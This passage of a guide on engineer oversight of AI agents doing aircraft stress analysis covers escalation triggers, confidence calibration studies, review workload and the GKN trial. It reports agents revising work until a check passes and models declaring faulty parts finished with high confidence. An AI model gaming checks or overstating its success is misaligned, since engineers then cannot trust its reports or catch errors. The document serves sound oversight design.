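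An agent that can see the comparison can easily defeat this trigger by accident. It may revise its model until the two numbers match, before anyone knows they disagreed. The release system should therefore record the first comparison and, if the numbers disagree, hold the result even if a later comparison agrees. Engineers can also defeat the trigger by widening the tolerance after a run of false alarms.

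### How far to trust the AI's confidence

An agent can also give each result a confidence score, and the firm can escalate the results with low scores. The scores should be calibrated, so that about 90% of results given 90% confidence are correct. They should also discriminate, meaning that wrong results get lower scores than right ones. Discrimination matters more for deciding what to escalate. If an agent is always 20 points too confident, the firm can subtract 20, but no correction helps if right and wrong results get the same score.

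The test closest to the stress office's work is on mechanical design. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write code for parts such as flanges, stepped shafts and brackets, then used geometry software to measure each part against its specification. When the models had one attempt and no feedback, they declared the part finished 98% of the time. In 14.1% of attempts, the model declared a part finished that looked valid but failed at least one requirement.

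The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how often they failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 99% confidence but succeeded in 36% of its attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 95% and succeeded in 90%. An engineer who saw only the confidence scores would have preferred DeepSeek's parts.

Rodrigues and colleagues then made the agents measure the final version of each part before declaring it finished. The share of wrong parts declared finished fell to 3.2%, and for three of the four models the stated confidence became informative. The measurement requirement seems to have made the difference, since agents that received the same feedback without it declared 14 wrong parts finished in 156 attempts, compared with 5 for agents that had to measure. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 13 tasks. One task could also reasonably be read in two ways, which gave an L-shaped bracket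 a depth of either 40 or 48 millimetres, so an agent could be very sure of its geometry and still build the wrong bracket. The automatic grader used one depth, and the mechanical engineer who checked its verdicts used the other.

Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested two models on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as dams, rivers and turbines. GLM-4-32B gave 81.4% of its answers the top confidence score of 5, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was better calibrated, but its average score was 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones, which leaves little room to set a threshold between them.

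Tests on programming tasks by Kaddour and colleagues gave similar results. After reviewing finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when the true rate was 22%. Given one successful attempt and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex would have scored the success higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better when they made their predictions before any work had begun, though the differences could be due to chance. One explanation is that seeing a plausible solution makes a model more confident, even when the solution is wrong.

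Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so the scores didn't separate the two any better. For Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5, it fell further on failures, which would make confidence a better trigger for engineer review, although this difference could be due to chance.

Stronger models seem to be less overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. The best models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these.

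For a severe part, even a large improvement would not be enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence reports from chat models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models. For the flap bracket, a model would have to distinguish a 0.01% chance of error from a 0.02% chance, which it can't do in steps of five percentage points. The study also found that stated confidence varied too little with task difficulty.

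People can also raise an agent's confidence without improving its work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how agents' confidence changed as they discussed a problem. Confidence rose by about 5.5 points when their final answer was right and 10.5 when it was wrong, and final confidence in the wrong answers was near 90%. If a firm has three agents debate each result before reporting a confidence score, it could therefore escalate fewer of its errors. An instruction to be decisive, or a summary that omits the doubts in the working notes, might have a similar effect.

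Low confidence is a good reason to escalate a result that no other trigger has caught, but a result that another trigger has held should never be released just because confidence is high.

### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to get a mathematical guarantee from a score that may be poor. Suppose the firm has 99 past results that engineers have checked thoroughly, each labelled "correct" or "wrong". For a new result, the method described by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues works like this:

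1. Choose a measure of how strange a result looks with a given label. A result labelled "correct" might look strange if its stress is far from a simple estimate.
2. Label the new result "correct" for the moment, and count how many of the 100 results look at least as strange as it does, including itself. If 40 do, the label gets a score of 40%.
3. Label it "wrong" instead and count again. If only 2 look at least as strange, that label gets 2%.
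4. Keep every label that scores above a chosen limit, say 5%. Here only "correct" survives.

Over many results, the method discards the true label no more than about 5% of the time, however bad the measure of strangeness is. The firm would release a result only if "correct" is the one label that remains, and send the rest to an engineer. If both labels remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is unlike anything in the reference set.

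The 5% limit applies to all cases, so the error rate among the released results can be higher. When a case keeps both labels, one of them must be true, so it never counts as an error. Suppose that 600 cases out of 1,000 keep both labels and 400 keep one. All 50 errors allowed under the limit can fall among the 400, an error rate of 12.5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this rate.

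The limit also has to suit the problem. Only 2% of the invented firm's results are wrong, so it could release everything and stay within a 5% limit. It would need a guarantee that applied specifically to the wrong results, which would require many known errors.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new results were equally likely to have come in any order. A new model version or product line violates this assumption, just when a firm most wants a guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes the same assumption. Its method takes any uncertainty score and finds a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen level, with high probability. This is closer to what a stress office needs, though the tests were on question answering. If the score is poor, the method has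 to reject most answers to stay below the chosen error rate. Guaranteeing an error rate of 0.015% would still require thousands of checked results.

### Whether the agent will stop and ask

Firms that hope to avoid much of this by having the agent call an engineer when it meets something unusual are relying on what the EDPS considers a flawed assumption about human oversight, because automated systems often can't judge the limits of their own abilities. One of the EDPS's examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in a British National Health Service programme, which missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks.

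The EDPS recommends building in checks on whether the conditions for reliable work are present. For example, a system that assesses welfare claims should alert a person when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. The equivalent for the flap bracket is a short program that compares the direction of every load in the agent's model with the load table. It would have caught the error without relying on the agent to notice it.

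However, there is some evidence that at least one AI agent asks for clarification more often when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

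But the figures cover only the times the agent stopped, and a safety case depends on the times it should have stopped and didn't. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were to request passwords or other access, which has nothing to do with whether the work was right. When people interrupted Claude, it was most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), which means the agent had carried on without something the person thought it needed.

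The agent that reversed the side load raised no questions because, as far as its report showed, nothing was unclear. The firm should still give agents a way to raise questions and instructions on when to halt, as the engineers in the GKN Aerospace trial did. It should place a hold whenever an agent raises a question, but it shouldn't treat a lack of questions as evidence that a result is sound.

Anthropic also argues against rules that make people approve every action, because they can cause friction without making anyone safer. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, but the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Letting the AI run and interrupting it when needed seems a reasonable way to supervise software work, because people can test and revise software before release.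 Anthropic acknowledges that the shift toward this kind of supervision may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Stress analysis is one of those fields, and interrupting the AI can't fix a faulty bracket that is already on the aircraft.

### Random selection

All the other triggers depend on someone foreseeing what kind of result might be wrong. A random trigger holds a few of the remaining results, so every kind of error has some chance of reaching an engineer.

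Suppose the invented firm's other triggers select 95 results a week, and two of the remaining 305 are wrong. If a computer picks 5 of those 305 at random, it will catch a wrong one about once every 30 weeks, so the random trigger is close to useless as a safety barrier. The EDPS warns that errors in the cases outside a sample may go unnoticed. It suggests sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. This helps to catch errors, but the firm should keep some selection purely random, or the sample will miss the same kinds of errors as the other triggers.

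Random selection goes wrong in ordinary ways. A busy engineer asked to "pick a few" will pick short reports. If the computer makes a new draw each time the agent reruns a job, a selected job can drop out of the sample, and the jobs that need rerunning are probably the ones with problems. The computer should decide once per job whether to select it, and keep that decision through every revision.

Those five results are mainly useful as a warning that the other triggers may be missing errors. Over four weeks, the engineers would check 20 random results and should nearly always find nothing wrong. If they found two errors, the firm would have good reason to think its triggers were missing far more than two wrong results a week.

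## Choosing the reviewer and limiting the workload

Suppose the triggers hold 100 of a firm's 400 weekly results for review (all figures in this example are invented). The chief engineer has the authority to reject any of them, but only 20 hours a week for reviews, or 12 minutes per result. A proper review of a part like the flap bracket covers the material, supports, model and loads, and takes 45 minutes on average, so 100 reviews would take 75 hours. The chief engineer in NSPE's case 86-2 had a similar problem and ended up sealing plans he had not checked in detail.

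The firm can divide the reviews between the chief engineer and discipline leads, senior engineers who each head a speciality such as fatigue or composite materials. The chief engineer then reviews only the results that a lead can't or shouldn't approve or reject.

### Matching a result to a reviewer

A reviewer has to know enough about the specific type of analysis to spot errors in it. Job titles are too broad to show this, since a stress engineer may have spent ten years on metal brackets and never analysed a composite panel. The firm should list who can review each type of analysis, and its release system should take the reviewer's name from that list. Similarly, under EASA's guidance, aircraft design organisations normally nominate only one compliance verification engineer for each subject on a product, so it is clear whose signature a document needs.

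The reviewer also needs the authority to reject the result without permission from whoever is waiting for the part. The reviewer's authority can still have limits. For example, a lead might be allowed to reject any calculation but not to accept a bracket with a negative margin.

Finally, the reviewer has to be independent of the work. EASA lets the verifier work alongside the people who created the compliance data, but not be one of them. With an AI agent, it is less obvious who created the data. If the engineer in responsible charge leaves out a load case when she sets up the work, the agent's analysis will leave it out too, and she is the person least likely to notice. She can check that the agent used the loads she specified, which would catch the reversed side load. But someone else has to check her choices, so a part whose failure would be severe needs two engineers, one to direct the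 analysis and another to verify it. A lead who wrote the agent's instructions also needs someone else to verify the analysis.

A result should go past the discipline lead to the chief engineer when:

- the lead directed the analysis and nobody else in the discipline can review it;
- it depends on a compromise between disciplines, for example when a higher temperature from the thermal team would weaken the bracket's alloy and the two leads can't agree which temperature to design for;
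- somebody wants to waive a requirement, such as accepting a negative margin for a limited number of flights;
- two engineers disagree about whether the result is safe, or one of them objected and later withdrew the objection;
- the firm has no established method for that kind of analysis.

In the last case, the chief engineer has the authority to decide but lacks the necessary knowledge. A chief who has worked mainly on engines, for example, may need to bring in an outside specialist before deciding.

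In slides from a seminar at its Goddard Space Flight Center, NASA (2023) tells engineers to try to resolve an issue at the lowest level first. If that fails, they can raise it through the center's management or the project's technical authority. This keeps small questions from reaching the chief engineer. But a lead may "resolve" a safety objection by talking a junior colleague out of it, so the list includes withdrawn objections.

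### How many reviews fit in a week

Suppose the invented firm has four discipline leads, and that each lead and the chief have 20 hours a week for reviews. Each week, the leads review 80 of the escalated results and the chief reviews 20. If each review takes 45 minutes, the leads need 60 of their combined 80 hours and the chief needs 15 of 20, so the leads and the chief both use 75% of their review time.

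The remaining 25% looks like slack, but the firm needs it because results don't arrive at even intervals. If the chief has nothing to review on Tuesday, that time is gone, and it can't help when three results arrive together on Thursday. A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time a result waits before its review starts:

waiting time = service time × u / (1 − u)

Here the service time is the average length of a review, and u is the share of available review time spent reviewing. For the chief, the wait is 45 minutes × 0.75 / 0.25, or 2.25 review hours. At four hours of reviewing a day, that is just over half a working day. If u rises to 95%, the wait is 14.25 review hours, or about three and a half working days.

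| Results sent to the chief each week | Share of review time in use | Average wait in review hours |
|---|---|---|
| about 13 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 24 | 90% | 6.75 |
| about 25 | 95% | 14.25 |
| 27 | over 100% | grows every week |

Only about five more results a week raise the reviewer's workload from 75% to 95% of capacity and make the average wait about six times as long.

The formula assumes that one reviewer takes results in order of arrival, that results arrive at random at a steady average rate, that none leaves the queue without a review, and that the queue has had time to settle. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are fairly short and a few are very long. A real office will break some of these assumptions. If every review took exactly 45 minutes, the wait would be half as long. If the agent worked over the weekend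 and delivered all 20 results on Monday morning, the average wait would be 7.1 review hours. If the chief rejects two of the 20 and later reviews the corrected versions, that rework makes 22 reviews and a wait of 3.5 hours. A firm can use the formula to see when a queue is about to become unmanageable, but shouldn't use it to promise delivery dates.

When a trigger, such as a request for a waiver, already shows that the chief must decide, the release system should send the result straight to the chief. If the chief's 20 results all went through a lead first, the leads would need 75 of their 80 hours, and the average wait for a lead would rise from 2.25 review hours to 11.25.

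These averages also depend on the work dividing evenly between the leads. If 40 of the 80 results concern metal parts, the metals lead needs 30 hours and has 20. The composites lead may have time to spare but isn't qualified to help. The firm can train a second metals reviewer or limit how many results the agent may have waiting for review. When the metals queue reaches the limit, the agent starts no new metals jobs until the lead has caught up. This slows the agent, but the firm has little use for unreviewed results.

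### How a growing queue becomes pressure to approve

A chief engineer whose review hours are 95% full may face complaints from project managers about the wait. Cutting each review from 45 minutes to 35 would reduce the average wait from 14.25 review hours to about 1.7, and no other change within the chief's control would help as much. But the chief might save those ten minutes by no longer opening the load table, and the firm's records would show only that the backlog had cleared.

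Approving is also quicker than rejecting, because a rejection needs a written reason, often leads to a discussion, and puts a corrected version back in the queue. A tired reviewer who is unsure about a result therefore has a practical reason to approve it, even if nobody has asked them to hurry. Managers can make this worse with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues warn.

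There is little direct evidence on how engineers behave under this kind of load. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. Other approaches included looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, concentrating on borderline cases, and choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

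The participants were exploring ways to do the task, and nobody's safety depended on their grades. But an engineer with a backlog could easily do the same, clearing the simple brackets first and leaving a difficult casting until the end of the week. The release system should set the order of reviews, based on how serious a failure of the part would be and when the part is needed.

Each week, the firm should also compare the review hours it needs with the hours it has. When the hours needed get close to the hours available, a manager has to add reviewers or slow the agent down. Longer days for the same reviewers are a poor substitute because attention suffers in long sessions. The firm could also escalate fewer results, but it should do so openly by changing the triggers. Otherwise the reviewers will in effect make that decision themselves by reading less of each report.

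### When nobody answers

If only one person can review a subject, approvals for a whole class of parts can stop while that person is on holiday. EASA expects design organisations to have a procedure for replacing an unavailable verification engineer, and the UK CAA expects the same in its version of the guidance, *AMC 21.A.239(b) Design assurance system*. Both leave the details to the organisation.

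In a sensible procedure, a missed deadline sends the request to someone else but doesn't release the hold. In the invented firm, if a lead hasn't decided within one working day, the request could go to a named deputy, and after two days to the chief engineer. If the chief is away too, it goes to the chief's deputy. If nobody decides, the result stays locked and the system notifies the project manager that the part will be late. The clock should run until someone decides, so that a reviewer can't stop it just by opening the file.

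The deputy has to know the discipline, have the same authority as the chief and be independent of the work. The engineer who directed the analysis is often the easiest to find but can't fill the role, because they aren't independent. The chief should name deputies in advance, since a project manager who chooses one on the day may choose someone likely to approve.

Letting the system approve a result automatically after, say, five days is risky, even though most escalated results are correct and delays are expensive. Automatic approval would release the wrong results along with the right ones, most often when the reviewers were overloaded. It would also leave a record of an approval that no engineer gave.

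For design work, waiting is nearly always safe, because nobody can make or fly a bracket that is still on hold. But waiting could be dangerous when the analysis concerns something already in use, such as a cracked pressure vessel at a running plant. The chief engineer should decide beforehand what operators will do if no answer comes, such as lowering the pressure or shutting down.

### The Challenger launch decision

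On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where two rubber O-rings should have sealed it in. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident uses testimony from both organisations to reconstruct how they handled that advice.

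The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past the first ring on that flight than on any other. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. The evidence was incomplete. Soot had also been found in a joint after a flight at 75°F, and when someone asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

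George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching. Then Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching.

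Lund told the commission that his company had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not. The same reversal can happen in a stress office. A reviewer who suspects that the flap bracket has the wrong load may not be able to prove that it will break. A sound procedure keeps the hold in place until someone has shown that the bracket is strong enough.

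The objection also never reached the people in charge of the launch. NASA divided the shuttle's management into levels, and Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, were at Level III. Reinartz's deputy suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, the program manager at Level II, but Reinartz testified that he decided not to. Late that night, Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings because he regarded them as a Level III issue that his level had resolved.

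The commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. Some of them said so in testimony, but after the accident it would have been hard to say anything else. It is clearer that they never had the chance to decide with all the facts. Thiokol's change of position made its objection look settled, and the managers who could have passed the objection on had argued against it.

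The invented firm can guard against this with two rules. Any objection that a result is unsafe goes to the chief engineer in the objector's own words, even if the objector later backs down. Nobody responsible for the delivery date can close the objection.

### Keeping the reviewer independent of schedule and cost

Before the accident, Mulloy had also controlled the launch constraint, the formal restriction on flying with the O-ring problem. According to the Presidential Commission, he imposed it in 1985 and then waived it for six consecutive flights. Officials at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Aldrich testified that the booster project had also not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports tracked it from flight to flight.

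NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent engineering authority that alone could waive technical standards and decide what counts as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in a FlightGlobal report by Graham Warwick.

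NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain an older version of the agency's rules, under which a technical authority's funding is separate from the project's and engineering managers sign the person's performance appraisal. These arrangements matter to a firm that wants its chief engineer to hold up work when necessary, because a chief whose bonus depends on delivery dates, or whose review hours come out of the project manager's budget, is less independent than they appear on the organisation chart.

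Complete separation between reviewer and project may be impractical for a small firm. Even NASA's older rules let a technical authority also serve as a project's systems engineering manager if the center's written plan included specific safeguards. A small firm could have a project engineer review other projects' results, or pay an outside engineer to review its own.

Separate funding and reporting lines don't remove the pressure, though. NASA had long had technical authorities by June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule lost the ability to manoeuvre properly while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. The crew regained control and docked. In February 2026, NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap. Its head, Jared Isaacman, said NASA had let engineering and operational decisions be influenced by its goal of having two companies able to carry crews. According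 to The Space Review, he also said witnesses believed the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

Technical authority may still have helped, since nobody knows what NASA would have decided without it. NASA later made the cautious choice to bring the capsule back without its crew. But if everyone in a firm believes that a product must ship this year, the chief engineer probably believes it too.

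### One final authority or several reviewers

When one person makes the final decision, everyone knows who made it and whom to ask about it. The decision is also fairly quick. One drawback is that the person may be away, but a deputy can cover for them. The other is that the person may be wrong, and having a deputy doesn't solve that. A chief engineer who misunderstands how a row of bolts shares a load will repeat that mistake every time a joint comes up for approval.

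A second reviewer could catch some of those mistakes. Suppose each engineer finds 67% of the wrong results, as in the earlier example where reviewers found four out of six. If two engineers reviewed every escalated result and their misses were unrelated, between them they would miss one wrong result in nine and find 5.3 of the six on average. The second reviews would take another 75 hours a week.

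This advantage disappears if each reviewer leaves the hard part to the other. If knowing about the second signature lowers each engineer's detection rate from 67% to below about 42%, the two together will find fewer errors than one did alone. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in a worked example of AI in hiring, where responsibility could become diffuse between two official overseers. They were filling in a planning template, so they didn't measure the size of the effect. The engineers' misses are also likely to be correlated if both start by reading the agent's report, since the same tidy stress plot could reassure them both.

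If one reviewer checks the bracket's loads and the other checks the model, it is clear who was responsible for each. But then only one person has checked the loads, and the firm has lost its second chance to find the reversed side load. To keep that chance, both engineers have to work from the load table and record their conclusions before seeing each other's. This is expensive, so it makes sense only for the few parts whose failure would probably kill someone.

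A panel is slower still. If three engineers are each available on 80% of days, all three are available on only about half. Having all three review the chief's 20 results would also take a combined 45 hours a week instead of 15. A larger group also doesn't guarantee that an objection will get a fair hearing. When Reinartz asked at the end of the Challenger teleconference whether anyone disagreed, none of the many participants spoke, although Boisjoly still disagreed.

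Panels are more useful for questions that need several kinds of expertise, such as whether to waive a requirement. The panel can advise the chief engineer, who makes the decision. NASA's technical authorities work similarly. Each is the single point of contact at their level, but according to NASA's Goddard slides, their response should come from the engineering community and may not be their own opinion.

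The chief should record every objection next to the decision, with the name of the person who objected. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the director of the Marshall center asked what had become of Thiokol's concerns and came away believing that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous.

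## What the reviewer sees and does

A qualified engineer with plenty of time can still approve the wrong flap bracket if she never sees the load table. The firm decides what its release system shows her and in what order. The most useful industrial example is the 2026 trial at GKN Aerospace, where an AI agent prepared the loads for a jet-engine structure and verified tools did the calculations.

### The trial at GKN Aerospace

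A neighbouring part of the engine had changed, so the structure needed a new strength analysis using new loads from the engine manufacturer. The shape, the finite element mesh and the analysis method stayed the same. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues built four differences into the new load data, all typical of the differences that take up engineers' time at GKN.

| What changed | What happens if nobody adjusts for it |
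|---|---|
| The file format | The loads tool can't read the file |
| The names of points on the structure ("left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard") | The finite element run fails |
| The units (imperial instead of metric) | The analysis finishes with wrong numbers |
| A new instruction to multiply all forces in the x direction by 1.04 | The analysis finishes with wrong numbers |

The units and the 1.04 factor are silent errors if missed, like the reversed side load on the flap bracket.

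Two GKN engineers did the load preparation with the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6. One of them had worked with AI agents before and asked for a plan. The agent's seven-step plan dealt with all four differences. The engineer approved it, let the agent finish, and then inspected its script and output files. The other engineer was new to agents and asked for one step at a time, starting with reading the inputs and then processing a single load case. This engineer inspected each intermediate result before requesting the next step. Both got the same correct result.

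The researchers then had the agent work alone on a longer version of the task, which included building and solving the finite element model. They ran it ten times, and a GKN expert who checked the logs and results by hand found all ten correct. In another variant, they told the agent to stop if the inputs didn't match the company's documented procedure. In all ten runs, it found all four differences and stopped before using the loads tool. Since one instruction determined whether the agent adapted or stopped, a firm should choose deliberately which differences the agent may handle itself. It could let the agent convert a file format but require it to stop for a change of units or a new load factor.

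The trial shows that an agent can do this job and that engineers can follow its work. It provides much less evidence about review, because the agent gave neither engineer a wrong result to catch. With only two engineers, the trial also can't show whether step-by-step supervision finds more errors than checking at the end. The ten runs all repeated one task, and even for that task they can't rule out a failure rate as high as one in four.

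The perfect score also came after the team had fixed several problems. During development, the agent couldn't see some of its tools, and wrong descriptions of others led it to fetch the wrong document. One company document gave a computing cluster setting that contradicted another document it cited. The models invented information, built on their earlier mistakes and missed details in long texts until the team switched to larger models.

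The team also had to add steps that experienced engineers knew but that were missing from GKN's written procedure. Such gaps are hard for a reviewer to spot, because the agent will leave out an unwritten step and its log will correctly show that it followed the procedure.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues noticed over-reliance in themselves too. They were more tempted to accept the agent's output once a second agent had reviewed it and agreed, and they read the conclusion before examining the log. They had built the system and watched it fail, so a busy stress engineer would probably do no better. The researchers suggest trying planted errors but offer no proven remedy.

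A likely reason is that people can mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion, according to MIT research reported in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026). If two agents read the same faulty load file, their agreement is no evidence that the file is right.

### What goes in the review package

Reviewers need evidence that the agent did not write. The release system can collect most of it automatically from the firm's documents and the analysis software. For the flap bracket, the package might look like this:

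| Item | For the flap bracket | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision requested | Approve the bracket's static strength for manufacture, for one issue of the drawing | Release system |
| Inputs and their sources | Drawing, load table and material data, with issue numbers and links to the originals | Document system |
| Assumptions | The bolts hold the base rigidly, and the side load acts at the same time as the main load | Agent, with additions from the engineer who directed the work |
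| Departures from the approved method | A coarser mesh than usual around the bolt holes | A program that compares the run's settings with the approved ones |
| Tool logs | The loads the analysis software received, its version and any warnings | Analysis software |
| Independent checks | 300 megapascals from a beam formula that used the load table, against 180 from the agent | Verified tool |
| What would make the result wrong | The side load adds to the main load instead of reducing it | Agent and the engineer who directed the work |

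The requested decision should be narrow. If the request is only to "approve the bracket analysis", someone could later assume the signature covers fatigue life, which nobody examined.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require the logs to link every file to the step that produced it, with the commands, the output, the time and a checksum (a short code that shows whether the file has changed since). A reviewer with 45 minutes needs the page listing the forces that went into the analysis software, because the reversed side load is visible there. The rest can go behind a link for an auditor, who may need all of it.

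Some evidence supports listing the assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, others considered how the outcome would differ if a key step changed, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse.

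Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, even though they worked less well. A firm therefore shouldn't design its package only by asking reviewers what they like. The last item in the table resembles those questions, so the evidence for it is weaker, and that item should be a line or two at most. Both findings come from writing tasks, where a reviewer can't look up the right answer in a load table.

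The agent's account of its own work also needs testing. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) change each factor a model gives as a reason and measure how often its output changes. A stress office could run a similar test. If the agent reports that it took the side load's direction from the load table, an engineer can reverse the sign in a copy of the table and run the job again. If the stress stays the same, the direction came from somewhere else.

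### Whether the agent should explain its result

An agent can easily add a page on why its result is right. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect the people who read them. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 real entries to a global health competition. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, some without AI, some with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with GPT-4's reasons as well.

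According to the working paper, evaluators with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as GPT-4 recommended, and the effect was larger when it recommended rejection. Adding explanations increased compliance, but the decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper, in which explanations led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to the explanations "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

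The evidence that explanations are dangerous in a stress office is mixed. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), explanations made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4 on subjective criteria. They made no significant difference on objective criteria, or when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

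The agent's report in effect recommends passing the flap bracket on the basis of an objective criterion, its margin of safety of 0.5. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think an explanation would have made the engineer more likely to accept that margin. The experiment is more relevant to matters of judgment in the report, such as whether a simplified support is close enough to the real one.

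Explanations also helped little in other experiments. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people were about as accurate with explanations as with a bare prediction, however persuasive the explanations were. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI model's errors when it explained itself, compared with 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In the revised version of their paper, however, the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance.

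*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. An explanation such as "loads were applied conservatively in accordance with the load table" doesn't help a reviewer, because she would have to redo the work to check it. She could check "Side load: minus 4 kilonewtons, from row 12 of the load table" in a few seconds. The agent should write explanations of this second kind, and the release system should show them only after the reviewer has made her own estimate.

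### A review in six steps

Suppose the invented firm's agent has analysed a straight tie rod with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres and an allowable stress of 270 megapascals. The customer's load table gives a pull of 6,000 pounds-force along the rod. A separate letter tells the firm to multiply that force by 1.04. These numbers are invented, but the two traps are the silent errors from the GKN trial. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

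1. She predicts the result by hand while the release system hides the agent's answer. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the pull is about 26,700 newtons, or 27,800 with the factor. Divided by 100 square millimetres, that gives 278 megapascals. She enters the number, and the system locks it.
2. She checks the inputs and units. She compares the forces in the tool log with the load table and with every letter or note that modifies it, and confirms the unit beside each number.
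3. She checks the method, including the supports, the load cases and whether the firm has validated the software for this kind of part.
4. She compares her prediction with the agent's result, which the system now reveals. She has to account for any difference large enough to turn a pass into a fail.
5. She decides whether to approve the result, reject it or send it to the chief engineer. If she can't explain a difference that matters, the hold stays on.
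6. She records her reason, with her own number and the documents she used.

The agent's report could contain any of these results:

| What the agent did | Stress in megapascals | Margin of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Used the right load | 278 | −0.03 |
| Left out the 1.04 factor | 267 | 0.01 |
| Read pounds-force as newtons | 62 | 3.3 |

The rod is slightly too weak, and both mistakes make it pass. The wrong unit is easy to find at step 4, because a reviewer who expected 278 will ask why the result is 62. Without a prediction, she might just be pleased with the large margin.

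The missing factor is harder to find. It changes the stress by only 4%, and a reviewer could easily attribute that to the usual difference between a hand calculation and a finite element model. If the firm told its reviewers to ignore differences below 10%, they would approve the rod. The acceptable difference has to depend on the margin. On a part with a true margin of 0.5, a 4% error in the stress would be harmless, but here it determines whether the rod passes.

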